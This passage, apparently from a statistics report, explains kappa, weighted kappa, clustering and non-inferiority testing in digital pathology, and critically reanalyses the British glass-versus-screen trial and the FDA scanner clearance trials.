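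With observed agreement of 0.95 and cancer in half the biopsies, chance agreement is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.90. If only 3% of the biopsies are cancers, chance agreement rises to (0.03 × 0.03) + (0.97 × 0.97) = 0.942, and kappa drops to 0.14. For the screen that shows no cancer, chance agreement is (0.05 × 0) + (0.95 × 1) = 0.95. This equals the agreement the laboratory observed, so kappa is 0.

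Many statisticians find the middle result paradoxical, since glass and screen agree in 95% of cases and yet kappa is close to zero. Kilem Gwet argued in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability and Its Variance in the Presence of High Agreement* (2008) that Cohen's formula overstates the role of chance, because people guess only when a case is hard. His coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two categories it is

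*p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average of the two methods' shares of positive diagnoses. For π = 0.03 the chance agreement is only 0.058, and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.058) ÷ (1 − 0.058) = 0.95.

For a rare and dangerous diagnosis, kappa's low value is a fair warning, and AC1 can be falsely reassuring. AC1 solves the paradox only if one thinks the two methods agree well, but they agreed on five cancers and disagreed on 50, which is poor agreement for a patient with a suspicious lump. AC1 is also 0.95 for the screen on which nobody ever sees a cancer, while kappa is zero.

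Kappa's weakness is that it changes with the case mix. The laboratories with kappas of 0.90 and 0.14 had the same number of mismatches in each direction. Comparing kappas between studies with different cases is therefore risky, and so is holding a study to a fixed standard such as 0.80. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, whose 1977 labels ("moderate", "substantial", "almost perfect") still appear in many papers, admitted that their cutoffs were arbitrary. Comparing kappas makes more sense when the cases are the same, as in the cytology validation that found 0.73 between two readers on glass and 0.72 on the screen.

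Unlike these coefficients, the four counts show whether the mismatches lean one way. Readers can also calculate every figure in the table from the counts, so a laboratory that publishes them doesn't have to settle which coefficient is best.

### Near misses and large errors

Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike. That suits cancer against benign, but for tumour grades a slip from 1 to 2 is less serious than one from 1 to 3. In *Weighted Kappa* (1968), Cohen let investigators give each kind of mismatch a weight for its seriousness:

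κ_w = 1 − (sum of weight × observed share) ÷ (sum of weight × share expected by chance).

Suppose pathologists grade 100 breast cancers on glass and on screen, each time putting 25 in grade 1, 50 in grade 2 and 25 in grade 3. The grades match in 80 cases. With *linear* weights, a one-grade mismatch counts as 1 and a two-grade mismatch as 2. With *quadratic* weights, they count as 1 and 4.

| The 20 mismatches | Ordinary kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
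|---|---|---|---|
| All between neighbouring grades | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| All between grades 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Quadratic weighting squares the distance between grades, so a one-grade difference counts as 1 and a two-grade difference as 4. By chance, half the cases would differ by one grade and an eighth by two, so the expected disagreement is (0.5 × 1) + (0.125 × 4) = 1.0. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. If all 20 mismatches in the 100 cases are between neighbouring grades, the observed disagreement is 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 and kappa is 0.80. If all 20 are between grades 1 and 3, the observed disagreement is 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 and kappa is 0.20.

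Investigators should choose the weights for kappa as early as they set the entries in an adjudication table, because the choice matters just as much. Most grading disagreements are between adjacent grades, which quadratic weights penalise only lightly, so these weights usually give the highest kappa. Readers cannot interpret a "weighted kappa" if the paper does not name the weights.

### Kappa in a recent breast study

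Kappa remains common. In *Leveraging digital pathology to enhance breast cancer diagnosis in low-resource settings* (2026), Semwanga, Serubugo and colleagues had two Ugandan pathologists read 100 breast slides on glass and then as digital images two weeks later. For each slide, they marked whether they saw features such as mitoses (dividing cells) and invasion.

On glass, the two pathologists agreed about mitoses in 54 of the 100 slides, with a kappa of 0.08. One had marked mitoses in 48 slides and the other in 52, so chance alone would produce agreement of (0.48 × 0.52) + (0.52 × 0.48) = 49.9%. Kappa is useful here because the 54% figure alone doesn't show that the pathologists did hardly better than chance. On the screen, they agreed in 76% of slides (kappa 0.52). For invasion, agreement was higher on glass (86%, kappa 0.69) than on the screen (72%, kappa 0.46).

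Other figures in the paper are harder to trust. In one table, the agreement between a pathologist's own glass and digital readings for lymphatic invasion is 0.76, but in another it is 0.38 for one pathologist and 0.07 for the other. Semwanga and colleagues also describe a slide scanner in one passage and static camera images in another, so it isn't clear that anyone read whole-slide images. The kappas between the two pathologists can be checked against the percentages in the paper, and those I've used here do follow from them.

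Good agreement also doesn't mean that the diagnoses are right. The slides came from patients with confirmed breast cancer, but the pathologists marked cancer on only 52 to 68 of the 100, depending on the reader and the method. Either many slides contained no tumour or the pathologists missed tumour on many of them, and we can't tell which from kappa.

### Several readings of the same case

When several pathologists read every case, they tend to have mismatches on the same hard cases, so their comparisons aren't independent. Statisticians call this *clustering* and measure it with the intraclass correlation (ICC). An ICC of 0 means that one pathologist's mismatch on a case doesn't help predict whether the others will have one. An ICC of 1 means that either all the pathologists have a mismatch on a case or none do.

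The *design effect* converts this into a loss of information:

design effect = 1 + ICC × (readings per case − 1).

When Snead and colleagues planned their British trial, they assumed an ICC of 0.8 with four pathologists per case, which gives a design effect of 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. The 600 breast cases would produce 2,400 comparisons between glass and screen, equivalent to about 2,400 ÷ 3.4 = 705 independent ones. This gave a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. If they had ignored clustering, they would have calculated a margin of 1.2 points.

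The trial's published counts allow a check on that assumption (calculated here, not in the study's report). The four pathologists' readings of a case form six pairs of pathologists, so the 2,024 cases contain 12,144 such pairs. Both pathologists had a major glass-screen mismatch in 103 of them, or 0.85%. With mismatches in 4.0% of comparisons overall, unrelated mismatches would have coincided in only 0.16%. The ICC is the excess divided by the variance of a single comparison:

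(0.0085 − 0.0016) ÷ (0.040 × 0.960) = 0.18.

The design effect is therefore about 1.5, so the trial's 8,096 comparisons gave about as much information as 5,300 independent ones. Clustering was much weaker than was assumed when the trial was planned. If four pathologists in a laboratory read the same 60 cases, their 240 comparisons would be equivalent to about 157 independent ones at the observed ICC and about 71 at the ICC assumed in planning.

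Readings also cluster by pathologist. If one of four readers struggles with the screen, that reader will produce mismatches throughout the set. A study needs more pathologists, rather than more cases, to show whether such readers are common.

A laboratory can allow for the clustering of readings within cases without a formula by *bootstrapping*. A computer draws cases at random from the study, with replacement, until it has as many as the study included. It keeps all the readings of each case together, calculates the concordance, and repeats this a few thousand times. The range covering the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval.

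### The British trial's 99.95%

The trial by Snead and colleagues is the best evidence so far on British practice, but its headline figure is easy to misread. They recruited 2,065 cases. Two were ineligible, 30 went missing in transit, and nine lacked data for the consensus diagnosis, which left 2,024. Sixteen pathologists, four in each specialty, read every case in their field on glass and on screen, producing 8,096 pairs of readings. The images went through quality control first. According to the trial's journal article, *Digital pathology for reporting histopathology samples, including cancer screening samples* (Azam, Tsang and colleagues, 2024), 766 of the 7,750 slides (9.9%) needed rescanning, mostly because of blurred areas or missing fragments of fat.

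The trial's headline result was that glass and digital readings agreed, apart from differences that wouldn't affect the patient's management, in 99.95% of cases (95% confidence interval 99.90% to 99.97%). Taken literally, that would leave about four mismatches among 8,096 pairs, but there were 326. The other 7,770 pairs matched, which gives a plain average of 96.0%. The plain percentages below, for each specialty and for each method against the consensus diagnosis, were calculated the same way for this report from the trial's published counts.

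| | Glass v. screen, published model | Glass v. screen, plain | Glass v. consensus, plain | Screen v. consensus, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 99.40% | 93.3% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| Gut | 99.96% | 96.1% | 94.1% | 93.4% |
| Skin | 99.99% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Kidney | 99.99% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| All | 99.95% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 95.2% |

Minor differences don't explain the gap, because neither figure counts them as mismatches. Counting them lowers the plain average to 7,354 of 8,096 (90.8%) and gives a model estimate of 95.74%.

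### Why the model's figure is higher

Snead and colleagues used a random-effects logistic model, a standard tool for clustered yes-or-no data. It works with *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of a match divided by the chance of a mismatch:

log-odds of a match = β + case effect + pathologist effect.

The case effect is positive for easy cases and negative for hard ones, and the pathologist effect works the same way. The model assumes that both follow bell curves centred on zero. The investigators converted the intercept, β, back to a percentage, which gives the chance of a match when both effects are zero, that is, for a typical case read by a typical pathologist.

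An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 90% of cases are easy, with a 99.9% chance of a match, and 10% are hard, with a 60% chance. The plain average is (0.9 × 99.9) + (0.1 × 60) = 95.9%. The log-odds are 6.91 for the easy cases and 0.41 for the hard ones, and their weighted average is 6.26, which converts back to 99.8%. The hard cases cause nearly all the mismatches but barely lower the figure for the typical case.

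A laboratory usually wants to know how many diagnoses will change across its whole workload, including difficult biopsies. A typical-case figure has a legitimate use, but it doesn't measure this.

The model's percentages also don't average like ordinary ones. The estimate was 96.78% for difficult breast, gut and skin cases and 99.99% for kidney cases. An ordinary average of the two groups would be about 98.3%, but the estimate was 99.84% when the investigators analysed them together.

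There is a further reason for caution, which comes from comparing the model with the data. For glass readings against the consensus, Snead and colleagues report 99.95% agreement and an ICC of 0.91. This ICC is on the log-odds scale, with the formula

ICC = σ²_case ÷ (σ²_case + σ²_pathologist + π²/3),

where each σ² is the variance of an effect. An ICC of 0.91 requires a standard deviation of at least 5.8 for the case effect. With a typical case at 99.95%, a bell curve that wide implies an average agreement of about 90%, and all four pathologists departing from the consensus in roughly 100 cases. The actual average was 95.3%, and all four departed in two cases. (These are also calculations made here.) The mismatch could come from the bell-curve assumption or from the way the software fitted the model. Either way, 99.95% is a shaky estimate even for the typical case, despite its very narrow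 confidence interval.

The trial's original protocol also included kappa. The investigators removed it in October 2020 and gave no reason in their list of amendments. Kappa would have been hard to apply to free-text reports because it needs a fixed list of categories.

### Did the trial beat its benchmark?

Snead and colleagues conclude that their result, 99.95%, exceeds the pooled concordance of 98.3% from earlier studies. The two figures are not comparable, because the earlier studies reported the share of diagnoses that matched, while 99.95% is an estimate for a typical case. The plain average in Snead and colleagues' study is 96.0%, which is below 98.3%. Its 95% confidence interval, allowing for clustered cases, runs from about 95.4% to 96.5%, and would be somewhat wider if it also allowed for differences between pathologists.

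But the trial deliberately included more hard cases than most of the earlier studies, so falling short of 98.3% doesn't mean that its pathologists did worse. The hard cases would explain the whole shortfall if concordance was 98.3% on routine cases and 85.5% on the harder breast, gut and skin cases. The 1,447 routine cases produced 5,788 pairs, which would have included 98 mismatches at 98.3% concordance. The kidney cases had ten mismatches. That leaves 326 − 98 − 10 = 218 mismatches among the 1,508 pairs from the harder breast, gut and skin cases.

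This is believable, since the investigators had planned for much lower concordance in those groups. But the model's estimates for the moderately difficult and difficult cases are 95.3% and 96.8%. Even if these are too high as averages, they suggest that concordance in the harder cases may have been above 85.5%, in which case it was below 98.3% in the routine ones. The claim that the trial beat the benchmark remains unproven without counts of mismatches at each level of difficulty.

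The investigators don't discuss the plain average in either publication. They describe the agreement as extremely high and the evidence as definitive, and they compare their 99.95% with the results of four earlier multicentre studies, which range from 95.1% to 99.2%. The plain average, 96.0%, would be the second lowest of the five.

Azam and colleagues concede one shortfall, in breast screening samples, where the model's estimate of 96.27% was slightly below the reference. They attribute it to biopsies that are hard to interpret by any method, citing the fact that digital readings agreed with the consensus slightly more often (99.89%) than glass readings did (97.57%). The 99.89% is a slip, because their results table gives that figure for breast and bowel samples combined and 98.23% for breast alone. Their argument still holds with the correct figure, though the advantage of digital reading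 shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 0.7.

### The result that survives

The last two columns of the table give better evidence for digital reading. Pathologists agreed with the consensus in 95.3% of glass readings and 95.2% of digital ones, a difference of 13 readings, or 0.16 percentage points. The same pathologists read the same cases both ways, so the enrichment affects both figures, and the comparison requires no outside benchmark or statistical model.

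A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 1 point worse on the screen to 0.7 points better. It allows for clustered cases but not for differences between pathologists in how well they adapt to the screen. It also treats the glass and digital readings as if they came from separate sets of cases, so it is probably too wide.

Agreement was also similar under the strict standard, at 89.1% on glass and 88.6% on the screen. The largest gap in any specialty was for gut cases, where agreement was 0.7 percentage points lower on the screen. The pathologists settled disputed cases by looking at scans, so the consensus isn't perfectly neutral, but only a large bias could hide a serious problem with the screen.

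The counts also suggest that most departures from the consensus had little to do with the method. Pathologists departed from the consensus 377 times on glass and 390 times on the screen, and their own two readings differed 326 times. If those 326 differences include every departure made with only one method, pathologists made about (377 + 390 − 326) ÷ 2 = 220 departures with both. So a pathologist who disagreed with the consensus on glass usually disagreed with it on the screen as well.

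Pathologists were slightly less confident when reading digital slides, giving the highest confidence score to 87.5% of digital readings and 88.3% of glass readings. The difference was significant according to the full report's abstract, but the p-value in the results is 0.053, just above the usual threshold. For routine cases, the difference was significant. Snead and colleagues suggest that the microscope's better resolution or pathologists' familiarity with it may explain the difference in confidence.

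### From the trial to screening policy

The UK National Screening Committee took up the trial's results quickly, discussing them in June 2023 and opening a public consultation that August. Its consultation paper, *Use of digital pathology in breast, bowel and cervical cancer screening*, gives concordance as 99.95% overall and 98.96% in screening samples, compares both with 98.3%, and concludes that digital pathology performs as well as the microscope. A reader could not tell from the paper that one pair in 25 had a clinically important difference.

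The UK National Screening Committee asked respondents whether they knew of studies that contradicted the trial, and reported that none did. But the main problem with the headline figure is in the trial's own counts, so a search for contradictory studies wouldn't have revealed it.

The UK National Screening Committee approved digital reading on 10 November 2023 as a "minor modification" to the screening programmes. *UK NSC minutes November 2023* (2023) records that many comments were supportive, some raised concerns, and members thought laboratories should audit their use of digital reading. The journal accepted the trial's paper a month after the approval, and the full report appeared in July 2025.

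The decision looks defensible because the comparison with the consensus supports it, even though the headline result doesn't. Some later claims went further than the trial, which found no gain in accuracy and no clear advantage in reporting time. In January 2024 the government accepted the recommendation, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Digital pathology to improve cancer screening and save lives* promised that digital images would make screening quicker and more effective and cancer easier to identify. Sharing images might speed up diagnosis, but the investigators didn't test that.

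By July 2024 the English and Scottish governments had endorsed the change, and the Welsh and Northern Irish governments were considering it, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Annual report highlights examples of UK NSC's evolution and innovation* (2024). England's guidance, *Digital histopathology in the NHS cancer screening programmes*, asks providers to set up their computer systems to identify and audit digitally reported cases separately from those reported on glass. It also encourages cervical screening staff to track how often pathologists go back to the glass slide.

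Laboratories that carry out these audits need a realistic benchmark. A breast department that expects 99.95% and gets 93% may conclude that its scanner is faulty or its pathologists are careless, even though the trial's own breast specialists reached 93.3%.

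## Testing that the new reading is not worse

The British trial's comparison with the consensus could not rule out that reading on screen was about 1 percentage point worse than reading on glass. Any study, however large, leaves some uncertainty, so it can rule out differences above a certain size but cannot prove the two methods equal. Someone therefore has to decide how large a difference would be unacceptable.

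### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a laboratory reads 60 cases on glass and on screen and compares every reading with a reference diagnosis. Only the digital reading is wrong in five cases, and only the glass reading is wrong in two. Digital reading therefore produces three more errors, a difference of 5 percentage points. A standard significance test gives a p-value of 0.45, so the laboratory reports that it found no significant difference.

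But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5 points better on the screen to 13.5 points worse, so the laboratory can't rule out 13 extra wrong diagnoses in every 100 cases. With 30 cases, it would have been even less likely to find a significant difference. If laboratories accept a screen because the difference isn't significant, collecting less data makes acceptance more likely.

A *non-inferiority* test assumes the opposite, that the screen is unacceptably worse, unless the data show otherwise. Before the readings begin, the investigators set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest worsening they will tolerate. After adjudication, they subtract the rate of major discordance on glass from the rate on the screen and calculate a 95% interval for the difference. If the upper end of the interval is below the margin, they call the screen non-inferior. A screen that is worse by exactly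 the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing.

With a margin of 4 points, the result can fall out in four ways.

| Interval for screen minus glass | Decision |
|---|---|
| −0.5 to 1.5 points | Non-inferior |
| 1 to 3 points | Non-inferior, although the screen is worse |
| −3.5 to 13.5 points | Undecided |
| 5 to 9 points | Worse by more than the margin |

The second row is correct because the test checks only whether the screen is worse by more than the margin. A scanner passed this way in 2024.

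### Where the 4-point margin came from

The trials behind American scanner clearances use a margin of 4 percentage points, which goes back to *Validation of Whole Slide Imaging for Primary Diagnosis in Surgical Pathology* (Bauer, Schoenfield and colleagues, 2013). Two pathologists at the Cleveland Clinic reviewed 607 cases that they had diagnosed a year earlier. The team scanned every second case, so each pathologist read about half of the cases on the screen and the rest under the microscope. Independent pathologists then compared the new diagnoses with the old ones. The team had estimated in advance that it might need 450 cases to reject the hypothesis that the screen's rate of major discrepancies was more than 4 points higher than the microscope's.

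Major discrepancies occurred in 1.65% of cases read on screen and 0.99% of cases read on glass, or about five cases against three. A rough interval for the difference, calculated from those counts, runs from 1.2 percentage points better on screen to 2.5 points worse. This is well within the 4-point margin, so the screen passed. But when the rate on glass is about 1%, that margin would allow a rate of about 5% on screen, five times as high. The cases were also fairly easy for this kind of test, because the investigators had not added difficult ones, and both pathologists had already read several hundred cases on screen.

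A non-inferiority margin of four percentage points suited a study of a few hundred cases, but much larger trials later used the same margin. The report of the 1,992-case Philips trial justifies it only by citing Bauer and colleagues and gives no clinical argument for it.

In a health service that reports 100,000 cases a year, a 4-point margin would allow up to 4,000 extra major discordances a year, and a 1-point margin up to 1,000. Not all would be errors, because the reference diagnosis is sometimes wrong. The number would probably also be below the maximum, because a system has to do somewhat better than the margin to have a good chance of passing. Still, it seems hard for a hospital to justify a limit of 4,000 to its surgeons.

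A more defensible margin would be based on the effects on patients. The laboratory could ask its clinicians how many extra changes of treatment per 1,000 cases they would accept in return for faster second opinions or easier access to old biopsies, and use that number as the margin. It could also set a stricter margin for diagnoses where a mistake does the most harm.

### The 1,992-case trial

*Whole Slide Imaging Versus Microscopy for Primary Diagnosis in Surgical Pathology* (Mukhopadhyay, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) reports the Philips-funded trial that opened the American market. The trial ran from July 2015 to September 2016 at two academic centres and two commercial laboratories.

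Eight pathologists screened 12,338 cases to fill quotas that the investigators had set for 20 organ systems after discussions with the FDA. The quotas were meant to resemble routine work but with a larger share of difficult cancers. Once the screeners had 120 benign prostate needle biopsies, for example, they skipped any others. They left out frozen sections, cytology, blood and marrow pathology, and cases sent in for a second opinion.

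For each case, one pathologist picked the slides needed for the diagnosis, and a second checked that these slides showed the diagnosis. After a few exclusions, 1,992 cases with 3,390 slides remained, or 1.7 slides per case, so the readers had little searching to do.

Sixteen other pathologists, four at each site, each read all of their site's roughly 500 cases with both methods. They alternated between batches of 20 cases on glass and 20 on screen. The order was random, and the washout was meant to be at least four weeks (the shortest was 27 days). They had the same clinical details both times, but they couldn't look up the patient's earlier diagnoses, order more stains or deeper cuts, or ask a colleague. They gave no diagnosis in 11 readings, which left 15,925.

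Two pathologists from other institutions compared each reading with the original report, without seeing the slides or knowing the method, and a third broke ties. They found a major discordance in 393 of 7,964 digital readings (4.9%) and 364 of 7,961 glass readings (4.6%). The difference was 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 1.01, far below the margin of 4. (The FDA's *IntelliSite Pathology Solution (PIPS, Philips Medical Systems)* page quotes 4.7% and 4.4%, which are estimates from the trial's statistical model.)

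Three authors worked for Philips, and two others, including the corresponding author, were its paid consultants. Blinded adjudicators from outside the study sites make it hard for a sponsor to bias individual verdicts. A sponsor's interest is more likely to affect the design, and both a wide margin and preselected slides make it easier for the new reading to pass.

### Results by organ

Rates of major discordance varied far more between organs than between methods. Prostate cases had the highest rates, at 12.0% on screen and 11.3% on glass, while gallbladder and appendix cases had none. The rate on screen exceeded the rate on glass most in endocrine cases (6.5% against 4.7%), followed by kidney tumours (2.5% against 1.0%), bladder cases and gynaecological cases. It was about one percentage point lower on screen than on glass for liver and bile duct tumours, salivary gland cases and perianal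 cases.

In the endocrine cases, nine readings were discordant only on the screen and two only on glass. Six of the nine were missed papillary thyroid cancers, which pathologists recognise partly by fine detail in the nuclei. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. One such result among 20 organ systems is unsurprising, though blurred nuclei on the screen are still a plausible reason for missing this cancer.

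Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue that the screen-only errors were random. They reason that if the scanner made some feature impossible to see, all four readers would get the case wrong on screen and right on glass. No case showed this pattern, and three of the four readers showed it in only three cases, all gynaecological.

This rules out a scanner that hides a feature completely, but it is much weaker evidence against one that makes a feature harder to see. Suppose the chance of missing a certain cancer is 10% on glass and 30% on screen. If the readers err independently, the chance that all four miss it on screen and all four find it on glass is 0.3⁴ × 0.9⁴, or about one in 190. A laboratory could include dozens of such cancers in its study and never see the pattern the investigators were looking for, even though the risk of missing each one had tripled.

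### What a difference of 0.4 points hides

The overall rates don't show how often only one of a pathologist's two readings of the same case had a major discordance with the original report, but other figures in the paper do. Of 7,596 pairs in which the glass reading had no major discordance, the digital reading had one in 157. Of 7,566 pairs in which the digital reading had none, the glass reading had one in 127. Both sets of figures leave 7,439 pairs with no major discordance by either method (7,596 − 157 and 7,566 − 127). Innolitics' *Philips IntelliSite Pathology Solution*, a copy of the FDA's 2017 decision summary, gives a total of 7,959 pairs, so the remaining 236 had a major discordance by both methods.

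| | Glass acceptable | Glass discordant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screen acceptable** | 7,439 | 127 | 7,566 |
| **Screen discordant** | 157 | 236 | 393 |
| **Total** | 7,596 | 363 | 7,959 |

(The glass total is one short of the published 364, presumably because one glass reading had no digital partner.)

The headline difference comes from 157 − 127 = 30 pairs, or 0.4% of the total. But the verdict changed with the method in 157 + 127 = 284 pairs, or 3.6%. Most of these changes probably reflect the inconsistency pathologists also show when they read glass slides twice. The trial can't confirm this because nobody in it read the glass slides a second time.

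A non-inferiority test measures only the net difference in errors, so its result would be the same if the 157 errors were missed cancers and the 127 were false alarms. Here the two groups of errors look fairly similar. According to the FDA's summary, the most common errors made only on screen included missed thyroid cancers, missed carcinoma in situ of the bladder, and moles and endometrial samples that readers rated as too serious. Errors made only on glass included missed carcinoma in situ of the breast, undercalled dysplasia in the airways and overcalled changes in the cervix.

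The table also allows a check on the confidence interval. If all 7,959 pairs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(157 + 127 − 30² ÷ 7,959) ÷ 7,959 = 0.21 points,

and the interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.79. The published interval, −0.30 to 1.01, is about 1.6 times as wide because it comes from a model that allows for clustering by case, reader and site. With a 1-point margin, the narrower interval would have turned a near miss into a pass.

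### How many cases a stricter margin needs

For paired readings, the margin and the share of pairs in which only one method is discordant largely determine the sample size. If the two methods are truly equal, the study needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × *d* ÷ *M*²

independent pairs, where *d* is that share and *M* is the margin. The 1.96 sets the chance of wrongly passing a system at the margin to 2.5%, and the 1.28 gives an equally good system a 90% chance of passing. With the Philips trial's 3.6% and a 4-point margin,

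*n* = 10.5 × 0.036 ÷ 0.04² = 236.

The required number of pairs is divided by the square of the margin *M*, so a margin one quarter the size requires 16 times as many pairs. If reading on screen is actually worse by a small amount δ, the divisor becomes (*M* − δ)², and the number rises further.

| Margin | Pairs needed if the methods are equal | Pairs needed if the screen is 0.4 points worse |
|---|---|---|
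| 4 points | 236 | 292 |
| 2 points | 945 | 1,480 |
| 1 point | 3,800 | 10,500 |

These are independent pairs. Judging by the width of its published confidence interval, the Philips trial's 7,959 pairs gave about as much information as 3,200 independent pairs. A similar trial with a 1-point margin would need about 9,500 pairs, or 2,400 cases with four readers each, even if reading on screen were exactly as good as reading glass slides.

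By the formula, a 60-case validation with one reader and the same 3.6% rate of one-way discordances could reliably rule out only a worsening of about 8 points or more. That figure is rough, because a study that small would produce only about two such discordances. A single laboratory therefore can't test a margin small enough to mean much to patients. It can use its cases to look for specific faults and rely on larger trials to estimate the average difference.

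### How noise helps a weaker method pass

Random errors from careless work obscure the difference between two methods. This makes it harder to show that one is better, but can make it easier to pass a non-inferiority test.

Suppose careful pathologists make errors in 5% of cases on glass and 9% on screen, a difference of 4 points. If they rush through half the cases and get 15% of those wrong with either method, the error rates become (5 + 15) ÷ 2 = 10% on glass and (9 + 15) ÷ 2 = 12% on screen. The measured difference has halved, though it is still 4 points when pathologists read carefully. Random errors also widen the confidence interval, which can make a small study fail, but a large one will now pass.

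An unreliable reference has a similar effect. If there are two possible diagnoses and the reference is wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the readers, a reading is scored as discordant when either it or the reference is wrong, but not both. The 5% error rate on glass then becomes a discordance rate of (0.05 × 0.90) + (0.95 × 0.10) = 14%, and the 9% on screen becomes 17.2%. The difference shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. However, if the reference tends to miss what the microscope misses, the bias makes the screen look worse.

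*Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system is comparable to traditional microscopy* (Wharton, Ranger-Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which sixteen pathologists at four sites read 2,047 cases on glass and on screen, more than 30 days apart. Adjudicators found major discordance with the original report in 8.00% of digital readings and 7.39% of glass readings. Both rates were higher than in earlier similar trials. The digital rate was 0.61 percentage points higher than the glass rate, with an interval from 0.35 points lower to 1.59 points higher, so digital reading met the usual non-inferiority margin.

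The investigators attributed the high rates to the original reports used as the reference. Site staff were meant to shorten these reports to the main diagnosis, but didn't because the work fell during the pandemic. Half the reports were longer than 142 characters, and one had 7,521, while the readers' diagnoses typically had 34. Adjudicators had to decide whether a few words agreed with a long report, and they found major discordance in 9.6% of readings when the report was long and 5.5% when it was short. Cases with long reports weren't noticeably harder by the trial's own definition of difficulty.

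Two Roche employees later compared the glass and digital diagnoses without the original reports and found major differences in 4.77% of pairs. For those pairs only, they then used the original report to decide which diagnosis was right. The major discordance rate was 2.97% on screen, 0.74 percentage points higher than on glass. The gap barely changed once most of the noise was removed, which suggests that noise had not hidden a large weakness. But this was an unplanned analysis by the manufacturer's staff, and it leaves out cases in which both readings were wrong.

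About 8% of the possible pairs were missing from the main analysis, often because a reader wanted more information or a specialist's opinion. These cases were probably harder than average. Adding back the readings that could be restored left the difference at 0.62 points.

An unusually high discordance rate on glass suggests that something other than the screen is producing errors. A laboratory can also test its study by slipping in a few deliberately blurred scans. If pathologists do no worse on those, the study isn't sensitive enough to detect a bad scanner.

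### The same margin on other scanners

Leica's trial of its Aperio AT2 DX scanner, by Borowsky, Glassy and colleagues (2020), is the closest match to the Philips trial. Nineteen pathologists read 2,045 cases on screen and on glass, with at least 31 days between the two readings. The cases were chosen to include more of the difficult diagnoses. They had more slides than those in the Philips trial (5,849, or 2.9 per case), and readers took about five minutes per case, compared with under a minute and a half. The major discrepancy rate was 3.64% on screen and 3.20% on glass, a difference of 0.44 percentage points (interval −0.15 to 1.03).

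The field is small, and these studies share authors. Bauer, whose study introduced the 4-point margin, is the last author of the Leica paper. Borowsky and Wharton co-wrote both the Leica and Roche papers, and Wharton worked for each company at the time of its paper.

The Leica trial also required the upper end of the interval for the digital discrepancy rate itself to be below 7%, according to an FDA record summarised by Innolitics. Roche's trial had no such rule and would have failed this one, because its rate was 8.00%. Wharton and colleagues question whether the rule is relevant. They have a point, because a study with hard cases or a poor reference can fail it even when the discrepancy rate for glass is just as high. However, the rule does catch studies so noisy that the comparison means little.

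Leica's next scanner passed despite doing worse than glass. Innolitics' *Aperio GT 450 DX*, a copy of the FDA's 2024 decision summary, describes a study of 1,161 cases from the earlier Leica trial. Ten pathologists read the cases on the new scanner, and the investigators reused the earlier glass results. Major discordance was 6.14% on screen and 3.66% on glass. The modelled difference was 2.40 points, with an interval from 1.40 to 3.39. The digital readings were clearly worse because the whole interval was above zero, but the scanner passed because it was also below the 4-point limit. In skin cases, major discordance was 10.57% on screen and 2.87% on glass.

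Because the glass results came from an earlier study, the gap could reflect stricter adjudicators or less careful reading the second time, rather than a problem with the scanner. A fresh set of glass readings would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The pass also depended on how the analysis treated deferred cases. Readers declined to give a diagnosis in 122 digital readings and 77 glass readings, and the analysis left these out. Counting them as failures would give (218 + 122) ÷ 3,672 = 9.3% on screen and (133 + 77) ÷ 3,708 = 5.7% on glass. The difference would be 3.6 points, and the upper end of the interval would almost certainly exceed 4. That count is harsh, because deferring is often the safe thing to do.

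| Study | Cases | Screen | Glass | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues | 607 | 1.65% | 0.99% | 0.66 (about −1.2 to 2.5) |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, Philips | 1,992 | 4.9% | 4.6% | 0.4 (−0.30 to 1.01) |
| Borowsky and colleagues, Leica AT2 DX | 2,045 | 3.64% | 3.20% | 0.44 (−0.15 to 1.03) |
| Leica GT 450 DX | 1,161 | 6.14% | 3.66% | 2.40 (1.40 to 3.39) |
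| Wharton and colleagues, Roche | 2,047 | 8.00% | 7.39% | 0.61 (−0.35 to 1.59) |

All five pass with a 4-point margin. With a 2-point margin, the GT 450 DX and the small Cleveland study would fail. With a 1-point margin, none would pass, although Philips and the first Leica scanner would miss by a few hundredths of a point.

Wharton and colleagues compared the six trials behind FDA clearances of different scanners and found that reading on glass did slightly better than digital reading in every one. If the methods were equal and the trials independent, all six would favor the same method only about 3% of the time, though the trials aren't fully independent because the two Leica studies share glass readings. Digital reading may be slightly worse. But pathologists had made all the reference diagnoses under a microscope, and most readers used one every day, so glass had an advantage unrelated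 to image quality.

They also suggest that regulators may no longer need a large diagnostic trial for each new scanner, because the results have been so alike, and that tests of image quality and usability might be enough. This would save a great deal of work, and the Philips, AT2 DX and Roche results support it. The GT 450 DX result fits less well. Its interval starts at 1.40, above the top of both the Philips and AT2 DX intervals, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Until someone explains it, there is a case for keeping the trials and tightening the margin. The FDA was still receiving such trials in June 2025. According to Innolitics, it cleared PathAI's viewing software that month after two studies of the difference in major discordance.

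## Comparing readings with and without an algorithm

A laboratory testing a scanner hopes for high concordance because the scanner should not change diagnoses. An algorithm is meant to change some of them, so 100% concordance between assisted and unassisted readings would mean that it had not improved any diagnosis.

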